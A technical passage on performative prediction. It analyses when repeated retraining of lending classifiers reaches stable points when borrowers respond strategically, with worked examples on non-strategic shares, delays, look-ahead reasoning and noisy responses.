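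Confining θ to between −10 and 10 makes 10 a stable point at p = 1/3. The fully strategic population then has three stable points, at −10, −2 and 10. Retraining from θ = 0 ends at 10 for both populations.

### When the groups differ from the start

Suppose now that the non-strategic customers average m₀, while the strategic ones average m₁ + bθ. The stable point becomes

(p·m₀ + (1 − p)m₁) / (1 − (1 − p)b).

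The averages m₀ and m₁ affect where the stable point is but not whether retraining converges, which depends only on (1 − p)b. With b = −1.5, p = 0.5 and m₁ = 1, raising m₀ from 1 to 3 doubles the stable point from 0.571 to 1.143. If m₀ = 0.4, the stable point is 0.4 at every p, because 0.4 is both the strategic customers' stable point and the best model for the non-strategic customers. Under the theorem's conditions, and leaving aside models at the edge of the allowed range, mixing keeps the strategic agents' stable point in place only if it is also the best model for the non-strategic people. The strategic agents' average gradient is zero at that point, so the mixture's gradient is zero only if the non-strategic people's is too.

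The non-strategic customers' average may also change over time, for instance in a recession. If m₀ moves by one unit, the stable point moves by p/(1 − (1 − p)b). At p = 0.5, that is 0.29 units for b = −1.5 but 2 units for b = 1.5. Lee and Zrnic prove a general limit: if the non-strategic people's data move by an earth mover's distance w, the stable point moves by at most

(β/γ) · pw / (1 − (1 − p)ρ).

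The denominator is close to zero when p barely exceeds the threshold 1 − 1/ρ. Retraining then has a single stable point, but a small outside change can move it a long way.

Lee and Zrnic measure how well retraining tracks a moving stable point by summing, over all rounds, the difference between the deployed model's loss and the loss the current stable model would have. If the non-strategic data and their share don't change, this sum stays within a fixed bound however long retraining continues. Otherwise the bound grows in proportion to the total distance the stable point has moved.

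Their experiment used simulated borrowers based on a data set of 30,000 credit card customers. A larger non-strategic share made the total smaller when the non-strategic borrowers' average features stayed fixed, but larger when the experimenters drew new averages at random every round. In all runs except those with p = 1 throughout, the non-strategic share shrank toward zero over the rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how a constant mixture behaves.

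### People who anticipate one another

So far, strategic agents have responded to the deployed model. Some may instead try to get ahead of everyone else by responding to the model they expect next. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, study this with "level-k thinking", an idea from behavioral economics. Level-0 agents are non-strategic, and level-1 agents respond to the deployed model. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is at level 1, predicts the model the lender would fit to their data, and responds to that model. In general, a level-k agent responds to the model that would result from k − 1 rounds of retraining on level-1 agents.

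Let q_k be the share of people at level k, with q₁ + q₂ + … = 1. If ρ < 1, where ρ describes a population entirely at level 1, Zhu and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point θ_S with

|θ(t) − θ_S| ≤ (q₁ρ + q₂ρ² + q₃ρ³ + …)^t |θ(0) − θ_S|.

Higher levels speed up convergence because agents who look ahead anticipate some of the retraining. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance between two different models by a factor of at least ρ. A level-2 agent responds to the model it expects after one round, so its data vary less with the deployed model.

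The stable point, θ_S, is the same for every mix of levels. Retraining at θ_S returns the deployed model, so every later model is the same. Agents at all levels therefore respond to the same model and produce the same data. As a result, nobody gains from deeper reasoning in the long run.

The account-use example shows both effects. With m = 1 and b = 0.5, the stable point is 2. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by 0.5 if everyone is at level 1, by 0.25 if everyone is at level 2, and by 0.375 if half are at each level. With b = −1.5, which the theorem doesn't cover, the factors are −1.5 for level 1 and 2.25 for level 2, so retraining doesn't converge if everyone is at the same level. In an equal mix, the two responses largely cancel, so the factor is again 0.375 and retraining converges to 0.4, the stable point of the purely strategic population.

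Zhu and colleagues also ran the credit simulator with mixtures of level-1 and level-2 applicants at ε = 0.5. Retraining converged to the same model for all three mixtures they tried, and it converged faster when more of the applicants were level-2.

The theorem does not cover level 0, because its sum starts at k = 1. Adding a share p of level-0 people multiplies the factor per round by 1 − p but also moves the stable point. With b = 0.5 again and half the population at level 0, the stable point falls from 2 to 1.333 if the other half are at level 1, and to 1.429 if they are at level 2.

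The mix of levels now matters because level-2 agents predict the next model as if everyone else were at level 1. That prediction was correct at the old stable point, but at 1.429 they expect the next model to be 1.714, when it will be 1.429 again. The result that the stable point is the same for all mixes therefore depends on everyone being strategic.

### Coordinated groups

Zhu and colleagues consider a group that makes up a share g of the population and follows one agreed plan whatever model the lender deploys. Everyone else responds selfishly. Since the group's data don't depend on the model, they steady retraining just as non-strategic people's data do, and the error shrinks by a factor of (1 − g)ρ per round. The paper states this for ρ < 1, but the same proof works whenever (1 − g)ρ < 1. If the rest of the population is non-strategic, nobody responds to the model and one round of retraining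 is enough.

Unlike ordinary non-strategic people, the group can choose its data. In the account-use example with b = −1.5, if half the customers agree to average 6 instead of 1, the stable prediction rises from 0.571 to 2. If these customers kept revising their plan in response to each new model, they would be strategic again, and the steadying effect could disappear.

A larger group makes retraining steadier, but its members don't always benefit. Zhu and colleagues show that when members gain exactly what the lender loses, and the loss is convex, the best result members can achieve gets worse as the group grows. This is because the model changes in response to a large group's data, while a tiny group can change its data almost without affecting the model. In another simulation, where members wanted to bring about a particular model, each plan worked best at about the group size it was designed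 for, and larger groups overshot the target.

### People who respond late

Until people hear about a new model, they behave like non-strategic agents. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond. A bank that retrains monthly will therefore see many people who are still responding to older models.

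*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) describes several forms of delay. In one, some groups respond to the current model and others to earlier ones. In another, each round's data mix the previous round's data with fresh responses. The table compares these with a case where half the people are permanently non-strategic, using the account-use example with m = 1 and b = −1.5. Everyone starts from the base average of 1.

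| Who responds to a new model | Successive models | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| Half at once, half never | 0, 1, 0.25, 0.813, 0.391, … | 0.571 |
| Half at once, half one round later | 0, 1, 0.25, 0.063, 0.766, … | 0.4 |
| A random half each round | 0, 1, 0.25, 0.438, 0.391, … | 0.4 |

The first three models are the same in every row, so a lender couldn't yet tell whether the missing responses were late or would never come. Retraining converges in all three cases. Delay leaves the stable point at 0.4 because late responders catch up once the model stops changing.

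Delay steadies retraining here because the feedback is self-defeating. When some people respond to an older model, their responses partly offset those of the people who respond to the latest one. With b = 1.5, the feedback is positive and pushes in the same direction every round, so late responses only postpone the divergence. Retraining therefore diverges under both forms of delay, but it converges to 4 when half the people are non-strategic.

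Brown and colleagues prove that, for any number of equally large groups with different delays, retraining converges to the stable point of the population without delays if ρ < 1. When they ran the credit simulator with three groups at ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, after which the rates became equal. Permanently non-strategic applicants would never catch up in this simulator, because at any stable model that gives weight to the changeable features, strategic applicants keep the lower risk scores they get by altering those features.

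The past can also matter, even without a delay, when outcomes carry over from one round to the next. In another example from Brown and colleagues, this round's outcome is 1 + ε(last round's outcome) + εθ. Under squared loss, retraining sets θ to last round's outcome, so that outcome enters the formula twice and each round multiplies any deviation from the stable point by 2ε. Retraining converges only if ε < 1/2, whereas ε < 1 would be enough if outcomes did not carry over.

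Adding a share p of non-strategic people whose outcome is always 1 changes the factor to (2 − p)ε. At ε = 0.6, more than a third of the population must therefore be non-strategic for retraining to settle. If ε is 1 or more, no share short of the whole population is enough. Non-strategic people weaken only the feedback that passes through the model, and the strategic agents' outcomes would still build on their own past values.

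## The view that any non-strategic share destroys stable points

In most of the examples so far, people who never respond to the model make it easier for retraining to settle. Jagadeesan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for classifiers with a cut-off. They find stable cut-offs when everyone is strategic and one stable cut-off when nobody is. But they prove that for every non-strategic share p strictly between 0 and 1, even one person in a thousand, no stable cut-off exists and retraining cycles forever.

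Jagadeesan and colleagues use this to criticize the usual assumption about strategic behavior, arguing that a theory of retraining shouldn't depend on every person being strategic. They don't offer it as a forecast of what lenders will see.

### The setting

Each person has one feature x, such as a credit score, and the lender accepts everyone whose x is at least a cut-off θ. The outcome y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if they would default, the reverse of the coding in the coin example. The chance of repayment, μ(x), rises strictly with x and crosses 1/2 within the range of allowed cut-offs. The lender minimizes the 0–1 loss, so rejecting someone who would repay is as bad as accepting someone who would default.

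On the base distribution, the best cut-off is the point where μ(x) = 1/2, above which everyone is more likely to repay than not. The paper calls this cut-off θ_SL, for "supervised learning".

Strategic agents best-respond perfectly, an assumption the literature calls "standard microfoundations". They know the cut-off θ exactly, value acceptance at 1, and face a cost that grows continuously with the distance they move. They either stay put or move exactly to θ, since a shorter move achieves nothing and a longer one has a higher cost for the same decision. Moving is worthwhile for anyone whose distance to the cut-off is at most the reach Δ, the distance at which the cost equals 1. The reach may depend on θ, but it is constant if each unit of distance has the same cost. Moving doesn't change whether the person would repay.

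The strategic agents' data therefore have a spike at θ, made up of everyone who moved, and a gap from θ − Δ up to θ, where those people used to be.

### Populations of one kind

If nobody is strategic, the data never change, and θ_SL is the only stable cut-off.

When everybody is strategic and a lender has data from cut-off θ, lowering the cut-off a little makes no difference, because nobody is in the gap. Raising it a little rejects the whole spike, which is a mistake if the people there are, on average, at least as likely to repay as to default. Their average chance of repayment rises with θ, so Jagadeesan and colleagues deduce that the locally stable cut-offs form an interval from the point where this average reaches 1/2 to the top of the allowed range.

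For example, suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], μ(x) = x, and every strategic agent has the same reach Δ = 0.3. Then θ_SL = 0.5. The people in the spike originally had features between θ − 0.3 and θ, so their average chance of repayment is θ − 0.15. This is at least 1/2 when θ is at least 0.65, and every cut-off from 0.65 to 1 is locally stable. (The numbers calculated from this example, here and below, are not from the paper.)

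The highest of these cut-offs are stable only against small changes. At θ = 0.9, strategic agents between 0.5 and 0.6 are too far away to move. The lender rejects them although most would repay, and could correct this only by lowering the cut-off all the way to 0.5. At 0.8 and below, the gap extends down to 0.5 or lower, so no such agents are left. The cut-offs from 0.65 to 0.8 are therefore stable against changes of any size. Milli, Miller and colleagues had already shown in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that the equilibria of a fully strategic population form an interval of this kind, with the performative optimum at its upper end.

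Even these cut-offs are stable only because of a tie. Suppose the lender has deployed 0.7. The gap runs from 0.4 to 0.7, so cut-offs of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7 all lead to the same decisions on the current data. No cut-off does better than 0.7, so it is stable, but retraining returns 0.7 only if the lender breaks ties in favor of the cut-off already in use.

### Why a mixed population has no stable cut-off

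Now suppose a random share p of the population is non-strategic, where 0 < p < 1. The proof shows that for any cut-off the lender deploys, some nearby cut-off has a lower loss on the current data.

1. **θ is the lowest allowed cut-off.** Nobody gains by moving to it, so the data are the base distribution. Raising the cut-off toward θ_SL reduces the loss.
2. **θ is higher than that, but at most θ_SL.** Everyone in the spike came from below θ_SL and is more likely to default than to repay. Raising the cut-off to just above the spike rejects them all.
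3. **θ is above θ_SL.** Non-strategic people just below θ are more likely to repay than to default, yet the lender rejects them. No strategic agents are left in the gap, so lowering the cut-off slightly lets in these non-strategic people and nobody else.

Non-strategic people are needed in the proof only when θ is above θ_SL, where they break the tie that held the strategic population's cut-off in place. Any positive share of them is enough, because lowering the cut-off brings a gain whether they make up 1% of the population or half, though the gain is smaller at 1%.

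The result rules out locally stable points as well as fully stable ones. The lender also cannot avoid the problem by taking small gradient steps instead of refitting fully. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the spike makes the loss jump at the deployed cut-off, so the loss has no gradient there.

### A slow climb and a sudden drop

In the proof in the paper's appendix, retraining raises the lender's cut-off gradually from θ_SL to about τ(p), a higher threshold, and then drops it back to θ_SL in a single step. The main text describes this as an oscillation between θ_SL and τ(p), which could be misread as the lender alternating between two cut-offs.

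Suppose the current cut-off θ lies between θ_SL and the lowest stable cut-off of the all-strategic population (0.65 in the example). The best refit is then either a cut-off just above θ, which excludes the spike, or θ_SL, which accepts the spike and all the non-strategic people who are more likely to repay than not. Any cut-off between θ_SL and θ treats the strategic agents the same way θ_SL does but rejects more of the good non-strategic applicants.

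There is no smallest number greater than θ, so on a continuous scale, a refit that places the cut-off "just above θ" may have no exact solution. In practice, lenders work with limited precision, and the cut-off rises by one step of the grid they use.

To compare the two options, note that accepting a person with repayment chance μ instead of rejecting them lowers the expected number of errors by 2μ − 1. Let A(θ) be the total of 2μ(x) − 1 over the base distribution between θ_SL and θ, and let B(θ) be the same total between θ − Δ and θ. The advantage of dropping to θ_SL over stepping above the spike is

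Z(p, θ) = p A(θ) + (1 − p) B(θ).

The first term comes from the non-strategic people whom the lower cut-off lets in, and it is positive for θ above θ_SL. The second term comes from the spike and is negative for cut-offs in this range, because most people in the spike would default. Z rises with θ and is zero at exactly one point, τ(p). Below τ(p) the lender moves up a step, and above it the lender drops to θ_SL. A lender who starts below θ_SL, or at or above the lowest all-strategic stable cut-off, goes to θ_SL in the first refit, so every starting point leads into the cycle.

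In the uniform example, A(θ) = (θ − 1/2)² and B(θ) = 2Δ(θ − 1/2) − Δ². Setting Z to zero gives a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

τ(p) = 1/2 + Δs/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

The table gives the results for Δ = 0.3. In the last two columns, the lender can set the cut-off only in steps of 0.01.

| Non-strategic share p | Turning point τ(p) | Highest cut-off deployed | Rounds per cycle |
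|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.650 | 0.65 | 16 |
| 0.19 | 0.642 | 0.64 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.62 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.527 | 0.52 | 3 |

As p approaches 0, τ(p) approaches 0.65, the lowest stable cut-off of the strategic population. As p approaches 1, τ(p) approaches θ_SL and the cycle shrinks to nothing. The swings are therefore widest when almost everyone is strategic, even though a fully strategic population has stable cut-offs.

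A lender cannot tell from the climb that a drop is coming. With p = 0, retraining from 0.50 raises the cut-off one step at a time to 0.65, where it stays if ties go to the current cut-off. With p = 0.01, the lender deploys the same sixteen cut-offs and then returns to 0.50. A finer grid makes the climb longer. At p = 0.19 with steps of 0.001, a cycle takes 143 rounds, or about 12 years of monthly retraining. A lender with five years of records would see a steadily rising cut-off and might reasonably conclude that applicants were getting better at gaming the score.

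Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated retraining on 100,000 people, half with a positive label and half with a negative one. Features were drawn from equally wide bell curves, centered at 1 for the positive group and 0 for the negative group. Retraining converged when everyone was strategic but oscillated substantially even when p was very close to 0. The simulated people behave exactly as the proposition assumes, so the simulation illustrates the proof but provides no evidence about real borrowers.

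### How much the lender gains by leaving

A cut-off fails to be stable if another one beats it by any amount, however small. It is therefore worth asking how large the improvement is. In the example, a lender at the old stable cut-off of 0.65 can drop to 0.5 and correctly accept more of the non-strategic people in between. The gain is

p(0.65 − 0.5)² = pΔ²/4.

With p = 0.01, this is 0.000225. Among 100,000 applicants, the lower cut-off would admit 150 more non-strategic people, of whom about 86 would repay and 64 would default. The lender would therefore make 22 or 23 fewer errors than the 27,250 it makes at 0.65. It would need data on roughly 120,000 people before the gain was twice its sampling error.

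Approximate stability thus survives. If we call a cut-off stable when no other reduces the error rate by more than, say, 0.1 percentage points, 0.65 is stable at p = 0.01. For larger p, the cut-off that comes closest to stability is the turning point τ(p), where dropping to 0.5 and stepping above the spike bring equal gains. That gain is

Δ²s²(1 − s)/(1 + s),

which is never more than about 0.09Δ². For Δ = 0.3, this means that whatever the value of p, there is a cut-off at which no refit would cut the error rate by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The worst case is p ≈ 0.62.

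However, retraining doesn't stay at these nearly stable cut-offs, because plain refitting acts on any expected improvement, however small. At p = 0.01, the lender leaves 0.65 because it expects to lower its error rate from 27.25% to 27.23%. After it deploys 0.5, strategic agents with features as low as 0.2 move up to the new cut-off, and the error rate rises to 33.9%. The average error rate over the whole cycle is 30.2%.

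A simple remedy in this example is to replace the model only when the expected improvement from refitting is worthwhile. If p = 0.01, a lender that requires an improvement of at least 0.1 percentage points would climb from 0.50 to 0.65 and stop there. If p = 0.5, the lender would have to require nearly 0.8 points for the same effect, and might then also ignore changes in the data that it should act on.

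Sampling error alone wouldn't keep the lender at a cut-off of 0.65. At p = 0.01, all cut-offs from 0.35 to 0.65 have almost the same loss on the data from 0.65, so chance differences in the sample could move the refitted cut-off almost anywhere in that range.

### If the non-strategic people differ from the rest

The proposition assumes that the non-strategic people are a random sample of the population, but there are reasons to doubt this. Milli and colleagues describe groups that find it harder to change their features, such as talented students from low-income families who know less about how college admissions work. People who find it hard enough never change their features at all, and they may have different features, or different outcomes at the same features, from those who do.

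Stability depends on whether the lender would gain by letting in the non-strategic people just below the cut-off. Suppose the strategic agents are as before, but no non-strategic people have features between 0.5 and 0.65. They might all have scores so low that they have given up on borrowing, or so high that they can ignore the cut-off. Then 0.65 is stable again, however many non-strategic people there are, because lowering the cut-off as far as 0.5 changes no decisions, and lowering it further lets in people who are more likely to default.

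Stable cut-offs can also exist if non-strategic people are common just below the cut-off but repay less often than strategic people with the same original features. Suppose their repayment chance is x − 0.2 (or zero for x below 0.2), so the best cut-off for them alone is 0.7. This cut-off is also stable for strategic people alone, since it lies between 0.65 and 0.8, so it is stable for every mix of the two groups. Lowering it slightly would admit non-strategic people who would mostly default, and raising it would reject the spike of strategic people at 0.7, who would mostly repay.

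In the previous section's account-use example, the strategic customers' stable point survived mixing only if it was also the best model for the non-strategic customers. The same requirement applies here but is easier to meet, because the strategic agents have an interval of stable cut-offs. If the non-strategic people's best cut-off is anywhere from 0.65 to 0.8, it is stable for the mixture.

If the best cut-off for the non-strategic people is below 0.65, and there are non-strategic people at every feature value, no stable cut-off exists. Any cut-off above their best one rejects non-strategic people who would mostly repay, and any cut-off at or below it attracts a spike of strategic people who would mostly default. A random sample meets this condition because its best cut-off is 0.5. So do non-strategic people who repay more reliably than their features suggest, for example because they have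 never tried to improve their scores. Whether the result holds in a given market therefore depends on who the non-strategic people are, which the lender cannot easily find out if the data don't show who has moved.

### Differing costs and approximate best responses

Researchers often make the strategic population more varied by letting the cost of moving differ between people, or by letting agents settle for an approximately best response. Jagadeesan and colleagues explain why neither change removes the gap.

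A higher cost affects whether a person moves but not where they move to. Suppose half of the strategic agents have a reach of 0.3 and half have a reach of 0.15. All strategic agents within 0.15 below the cut-off still move, which leaves an empty gap just below it. The cut-offs from 0.625 to 0.65 are stable in this population if everyone is strategic, but the same proof as before shows that none of them are stable if any random share of people is non-strategic.

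Differences in reach can destroy the stable cut-offs even of a fully strategic population. Suppose reaches are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, independently of x. Nobody is completely non-strategic, but just below any cut-off are a few people whose reach is too short to get them to it. If the cut-off is above θ_SL, these people are more likely to repay than not, so the lender does better by lowering it slightly. If it is at or below θ_SL, the lender does better by raising it above the spike. The people with too little reach play the same role as the non-strategic share in the original proof.

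Under approximate best response, some agents move farther than necessary, so the spike becomes a cluster at and above the cut-off. Agents who move still never stop short of the cut-off, since they would be rejected despite the effort. The gap below the cut-off therefore remains, and there is still a gain from accepting the non-strategic people in it. Strategic agents fill the gap only if some of them misjudge where the cut-off is, and Jagadeesan and colleagues use responses with this kind of error to restore stable points.

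### Why this does not contradict the contraction theorem

According to the previous section, non-strategic people make the data less sensitive to the model, and retraining settles once the sensitivity is low enough. In the uniform example, the sensitivity falls as p rises, but retraining never settles.

To see how sensitive the data are, raise the cut-off by a small amount d. The spike contains a share Δ of the strategic agents, and nearly all of them move up by d. A share d of the strategic agents, at the bottom edge of the old gap, can no longer reach the cut-off and stay at their original features, a distance of about Δ below where they were. Each of these changes adds about Δd to the earth mover's distance. The strategic agents' data thus have a sensitivity of about 2Δ, and the mixed population's is about

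2(1 − p)Δ.

With Δ = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this is 0.006. For squared loss, where ρ equals the sensitivity, each round of retraining would shrink the distance to a stable point to less than a hundredth of its previous value. But under the 0–1 loss, there is no stable point.

Jagadeesan and colleagues give an example of this kind in an appendix, combining uniform features with a linear cost of moving. It shows that a finite sensitivity doesn't guarantee a stable point in classification. The data in this example shift only slightly when the cut-off does, whereas in Farina and Perdomo's example, described earlier, the outcome itself jumps as the prediction passes 1/2. Farina and Perdomo mention a real case of such a jump in Wisconsin's public schools, where students' chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cut-off for predicted risk.

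The contraction theorem doesn't apply because the 0–1 loss is neither smooth nor convex. Its proof relies on a small shift in the data having only a small effect on how the lender compares candidate models. But if the spike moves from just below a candidate cut-off to just above it, the decision under that cut-off changes for everyone in the spike at once.

Perdomo and colleagues' more general existence theorem doesn't guarantee a stable point here either, because it still requires a continuous and convex loss. The uniform example meets the theorem's other conditions, so it must lack a stable point because its loss doesn't meet this requirement.

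The non-strategic people do contribute some curvature. On their data alone, the average loss of a cut-off φ is 1/4 + (φ − 1/2)², which is strongly convex. In the previous section, this kind of curvature compensated for a strategic population whose average loss was convex but not strongly convex. Here the strategic agents' average loss is flat across the gap and jumps at the spike, so it isn't convex, and adding a parabola doesn't remove the jump.

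Perfect best response can also violate the sensitivity condition, depending on the cost of moving. In another appendix example, x is again uniform on [0, 1], but moving from x to x′ costs |x² − x′²|. A cut-off of 1 is then just within everyone's reach. If the lender raises it to 1.01, about 14% of strategic agents give up and stay near 0, and if the lender raises it only to 1.0001, about 1.4% do. A change a hundred times smaller makes the response only ten times smaller, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of response to change.

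### Replacing the 0–1 loss

Few lenders minimize the 0–1 loss directly, because doing so is computationally difficult with many features. Most fit a model by minimizing a smooth loss and then apply a cut-off to its predictions. This can bring back stable points.

In the uniform example, suppose the lender fits a straight line to the outcomes by least squares and accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 1/2. A least-squares line always passes through the point given by the average feature and the average outcome. Since half of the population would repay, the line crosses 1/2 exactly at the average feature, which becomes the new cut-off. Strategic agents raise this average by Δ²/2 wherever the cut-off is, as long as it lies between Δ and 1. Retraining therefore reaches the cut-off

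1/2 + (1 − p)Δ²/2

in a single round and stays there. For Δ = 0.3, this is 0.545 if everyone is strategic, 0.5225 if half are, and 0.5 if nobody is. A stable cut-off now exists for every p and changes only gradually as p does.

The stable cut-off doesn't minimize errors, even on the data it produces. At p = 0.5, raising it from 0.5225 to just above the spike would lower the error rate on the current data by 3.8 percentage points. The lender doesn't raise it because the line is fitted by least squares, which measures how far each prediction is from the outcome, not how many decisions are wrong. The stable cut-off has an error rate of 28.9%, while the endless cycle under the 0–1 loss averages 28.2% with a grid step of 0.01. A lender who cares only about the number of wrong decisions would do slightly better with the cycle, although applicants might object to a cut-off that keeps changing.

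Other smooth losses lead to other cut-offs, and some may do better than least squares. The logistic loss tracked accuracy in the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, but the applicants in that simulation did not leave a gap below the cut-off or bunch up at it.

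## The view that imprecise responses bring stable points back

Perfect best response leaves a gap just below the cut-off and a spike exactly at it, and any random share of non-strategic people then makes every cut-off unstable. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute this instability to the precision of the response. They propose a model in which people still respond to the classifier, but each misjudges the cut-off a little. These errors fill the gap and flatten the spike, so a locally stable point exists for every mix of strategic and non-strategic people. However, a lender who refits fully may still leave such a point.

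### Aggregate smoothness

Let g(θ, φ) be the slope of the decoupled risk R(θ, φ) in φ. It measures how the loss on the data from θ changes as the lender adjusts the candidate model φ. A population satisfies aggregate smoothness if this slope exists everywhere and is continuous in both θ and φ.

For a single cut-off and the 0–1 loss, the slope has a simple form. Let f_θ(x, y) be the density of people with feature x and outcome y after the lender has deployed θ. Then

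g(θ, φ) = f_θ(φ, 1) − f_θ(φ, 0).

Raising the cut-off slightly above φ rejects the people at φ. This adds an error for everyone there who would repay and removes one for everyone who would default. So at a cut-off inside the allowed range, the loss has zero slope when the people who end up there are as likely to repay as to default. If the density exists and is continuous in both x and θ, the population satisfies aggregate smoothness. Perfect best response violates aggregate smoothness because the spike has no density, so the loss jumps at the deployed cut-off.

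Aggregate smoothness restricts the population's combined response but not individual motives. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that any distribution map that keeps the overall share of repayers fixed can arise from some pattern of individual behavior, though possibly a strange one.

### Existence of a locally stable point

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that aggregate smoothness guarantees a locally stable point if the allowed models form a closed, bounded and convex set. They prove this by considering a lender who takes one small gradient step instead of fully refitting the model.

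1. **Define the step.** From θ, the lender moves to T(θ) = Proj(θ − η g(θ, θ)). Here η is a positive step size, and Proj returns any model outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed one. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, but a step that lowers the loss needs a minus.)
2. **The step is continuous.** Aggregate smoothness makes g(θ, θ) continuous in θ. Projection onto a convex set never moves two points farther apart, so it is continuous too.
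3. **Some model stays in place.** Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it is.
4. **That model is locally stable.** If it lies inside the set, its slope must be zero. If it lies on the edge, the step points out of the set, so no small allowed change lowers the loss to first order.

The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex, so it covers the 0–1 loss. But it establishes only a weaker kind of stability, which requires a zero slope and doesn't guarantee a local minimum. For example, if people with higher scores were less likely to repay, the cut-off where repayment and default are equally likely would be the worst one available, but it would still count as locally stable.

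Adding non-strategic people preserves aggregate smoothness. The slope of a mixture is the weighted average of the slopes of its parts,

g(θ, φ) = p R0′(φ) + (1 − p) g_S(θ, φ),

where R0′ is the slope of the loss on the base distribution and g_S is the slope on the strategic agents' data. If both are continuous, so is their average. A locally stable point therefore exists for every p from 0 to 1. The same argument works when the non-strategic people are not a random sample, as long as the loss on their own data has a continuous slope.

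### The precedent of public forecasts

Economists used Brouwer's theorem for a similar purpose in the 1950s. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public forecast can still come true. Their example was the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, considered voters who respond to a forecast by switching to the predicted winner or to the underdog.

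Grunberg and Modigliani's answer generalizes the earlier graphical argument with the square and its diagonal. R(P) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces P. If R is continuous and bounded, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a P with P = R(P). They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private forecast.

Machine learning changes the problem in two ways. First, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model usually can't predict perfectly even when nobody reacts to it. A stable model therefore only has to do at least as well as the other available models on its own data, whereas the forecast of 1954 had to equal the outcome. Second, one applies Brouwer's theorem to a gradient step instead of full retraining. Under the 0–1 loss, a tiny change in the data can make the best refit jump from one cut-off to a distant one, and Brouwer's theorem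 doesn't cover maps with such jumps. The gradient step avoids the jump because it depends only on the slope at the deployed cut-off.

Critics of the 1954 result also raised the difference between whether a correct forecast exists and whether a forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people believe the forecast. He also reports a 1964 analysis by Rothschild of a market for farm products, in which the price settles after shrinking swings if the public forecast is exactly right but never settles if it is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange with uncertain outcomes, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.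 Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, observes that the original proofs gave no efficient way to find the forecast.

A lender who retrains doesn't have to know how borrowers respond, but still has to reach the stable point somehow.

### Noisy response

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response, a concrete model of behavior that satisfies aggregate smoothness. Each strategic agent best-responds to a misperceived cut-off, θ + ξ, where ξ is the agent's own error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With several features, the errors apply to all the classifier's weights.

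An agent with feature x and reach Δ moves to θ + ξ if that point is above x and at most Δ away. Otherwise the agent stays put, believing either that they already qualify or that the cut-off is out of reach. Agents who move with a negative error stop short of the cut-off and are rejected, while those with a positive error go farther than they need to. The error may come from misunderstanding the rule, imperfect control over one's features or a lack of information. The model allows errors even when the lender publishes the full rule, and a field experiment in Kenya, discussed later, supports this assumption.

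The density of the strategic agents' data at x is now the sum of two terms. One is the base density at x times the probability that an agent there does not move. The other is the normal density at x − θ times the share of agents who started within Δ below x. Both are continuous in x and θ, so the population satisfies aggregate smoothness for every σ above 0.

Adding the error to people's actions would also smooth the data, but it would make some people act against their own interest. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, the reach is 0.3 and cost is proportional to distance. For an agent at 0.4, the cost of moving to 0.7 equals the benefit of acceptance. If a random slip carried the agent on to 0.8, the cost would be a third more than the benefit. Random slips would also move people who never meant to respond. When the error is in the target instead, an agent at 0.4 who thinks the cut-off is 0.8 stays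 at 0.4. No one takes on a cost greater than the benefit, and the paper's results on the burden to applicants depend on this.

The noise also limits how fast the data can change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Under noisy response, it satisfies

TV(D_S(θ), D_S(θ′)) ≤ |θ − θ′| / (2σ).

This holds because an agent's new features depend only on the original features and the perceived cut-off. Changing θ to θ′ shifts the bell curve of perceived cut-offs by |θ − θ′|, and two bell curves of width σ that far apart differ by at most the amount on the right. At σ = 0.3, raising the cut-off by 0.01 can change the probability of any event by at most 1.7 percentage points. At σ = 0.01, the limit is 50 percentage points.

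The sensitivity in earth mover's distance is therefore finite for any cost function, including the one with squared features, for which perfect best response gave no finite sensitivity. If nobody moves farther than Δ, the mixed population's ε is at most (1 − p)Δ/(2σ). Jagadeesan and colleagues say that this implies convergence for smooth and strongly convex losses. But the contraction theorem still requires ε to be below γ/β, which this bound doesn't ensure when σ is small.

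Some other departures from perfect best response don't restore stable points. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) lists noisy response among several alternatives and studies agents who best-respond to a weighted combination of past classifiers. At a stable cut-off, recent cut-offs would all be the same, so these agents would aim at exactly that point and recreate the spike and the gap.

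### Where the stable point lies

Suppose again that the non-strategic people are a random sample, so θ_SL is the best cut-off for them. At any deployed cut-off up to θ_SL, the strategic agents' slope is negative. Those who move to the cut-off come from below it, so most of them would default, and those already there are no more likely to repay than to default. The smallest stable cut-off of a fully strategic noisy population, θ_NR, is therefore above θ_SL.

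When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture's slope is negative at θ_SL, where the non-strategic part is zero and the strategic part is negative. It is positive at θ_NR, where the strategic part is zero and the non-strategic part is positive. The slope changes continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between. A locally stable cut-off therefore lies strictly between θ_SL and θ_NR, provided θ_NR is not at the edge of the allowed range. In the account-use example, by contrast, mixing could push the stable point off to infinity.

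The uniform example allows an exact answer. Let k = 1/(σ√(2π)), the height of the normal density at its center, and let Φ be the normal distribution function. Setting the slope to zero gives the locally stable cut-off 1/2 + u, where

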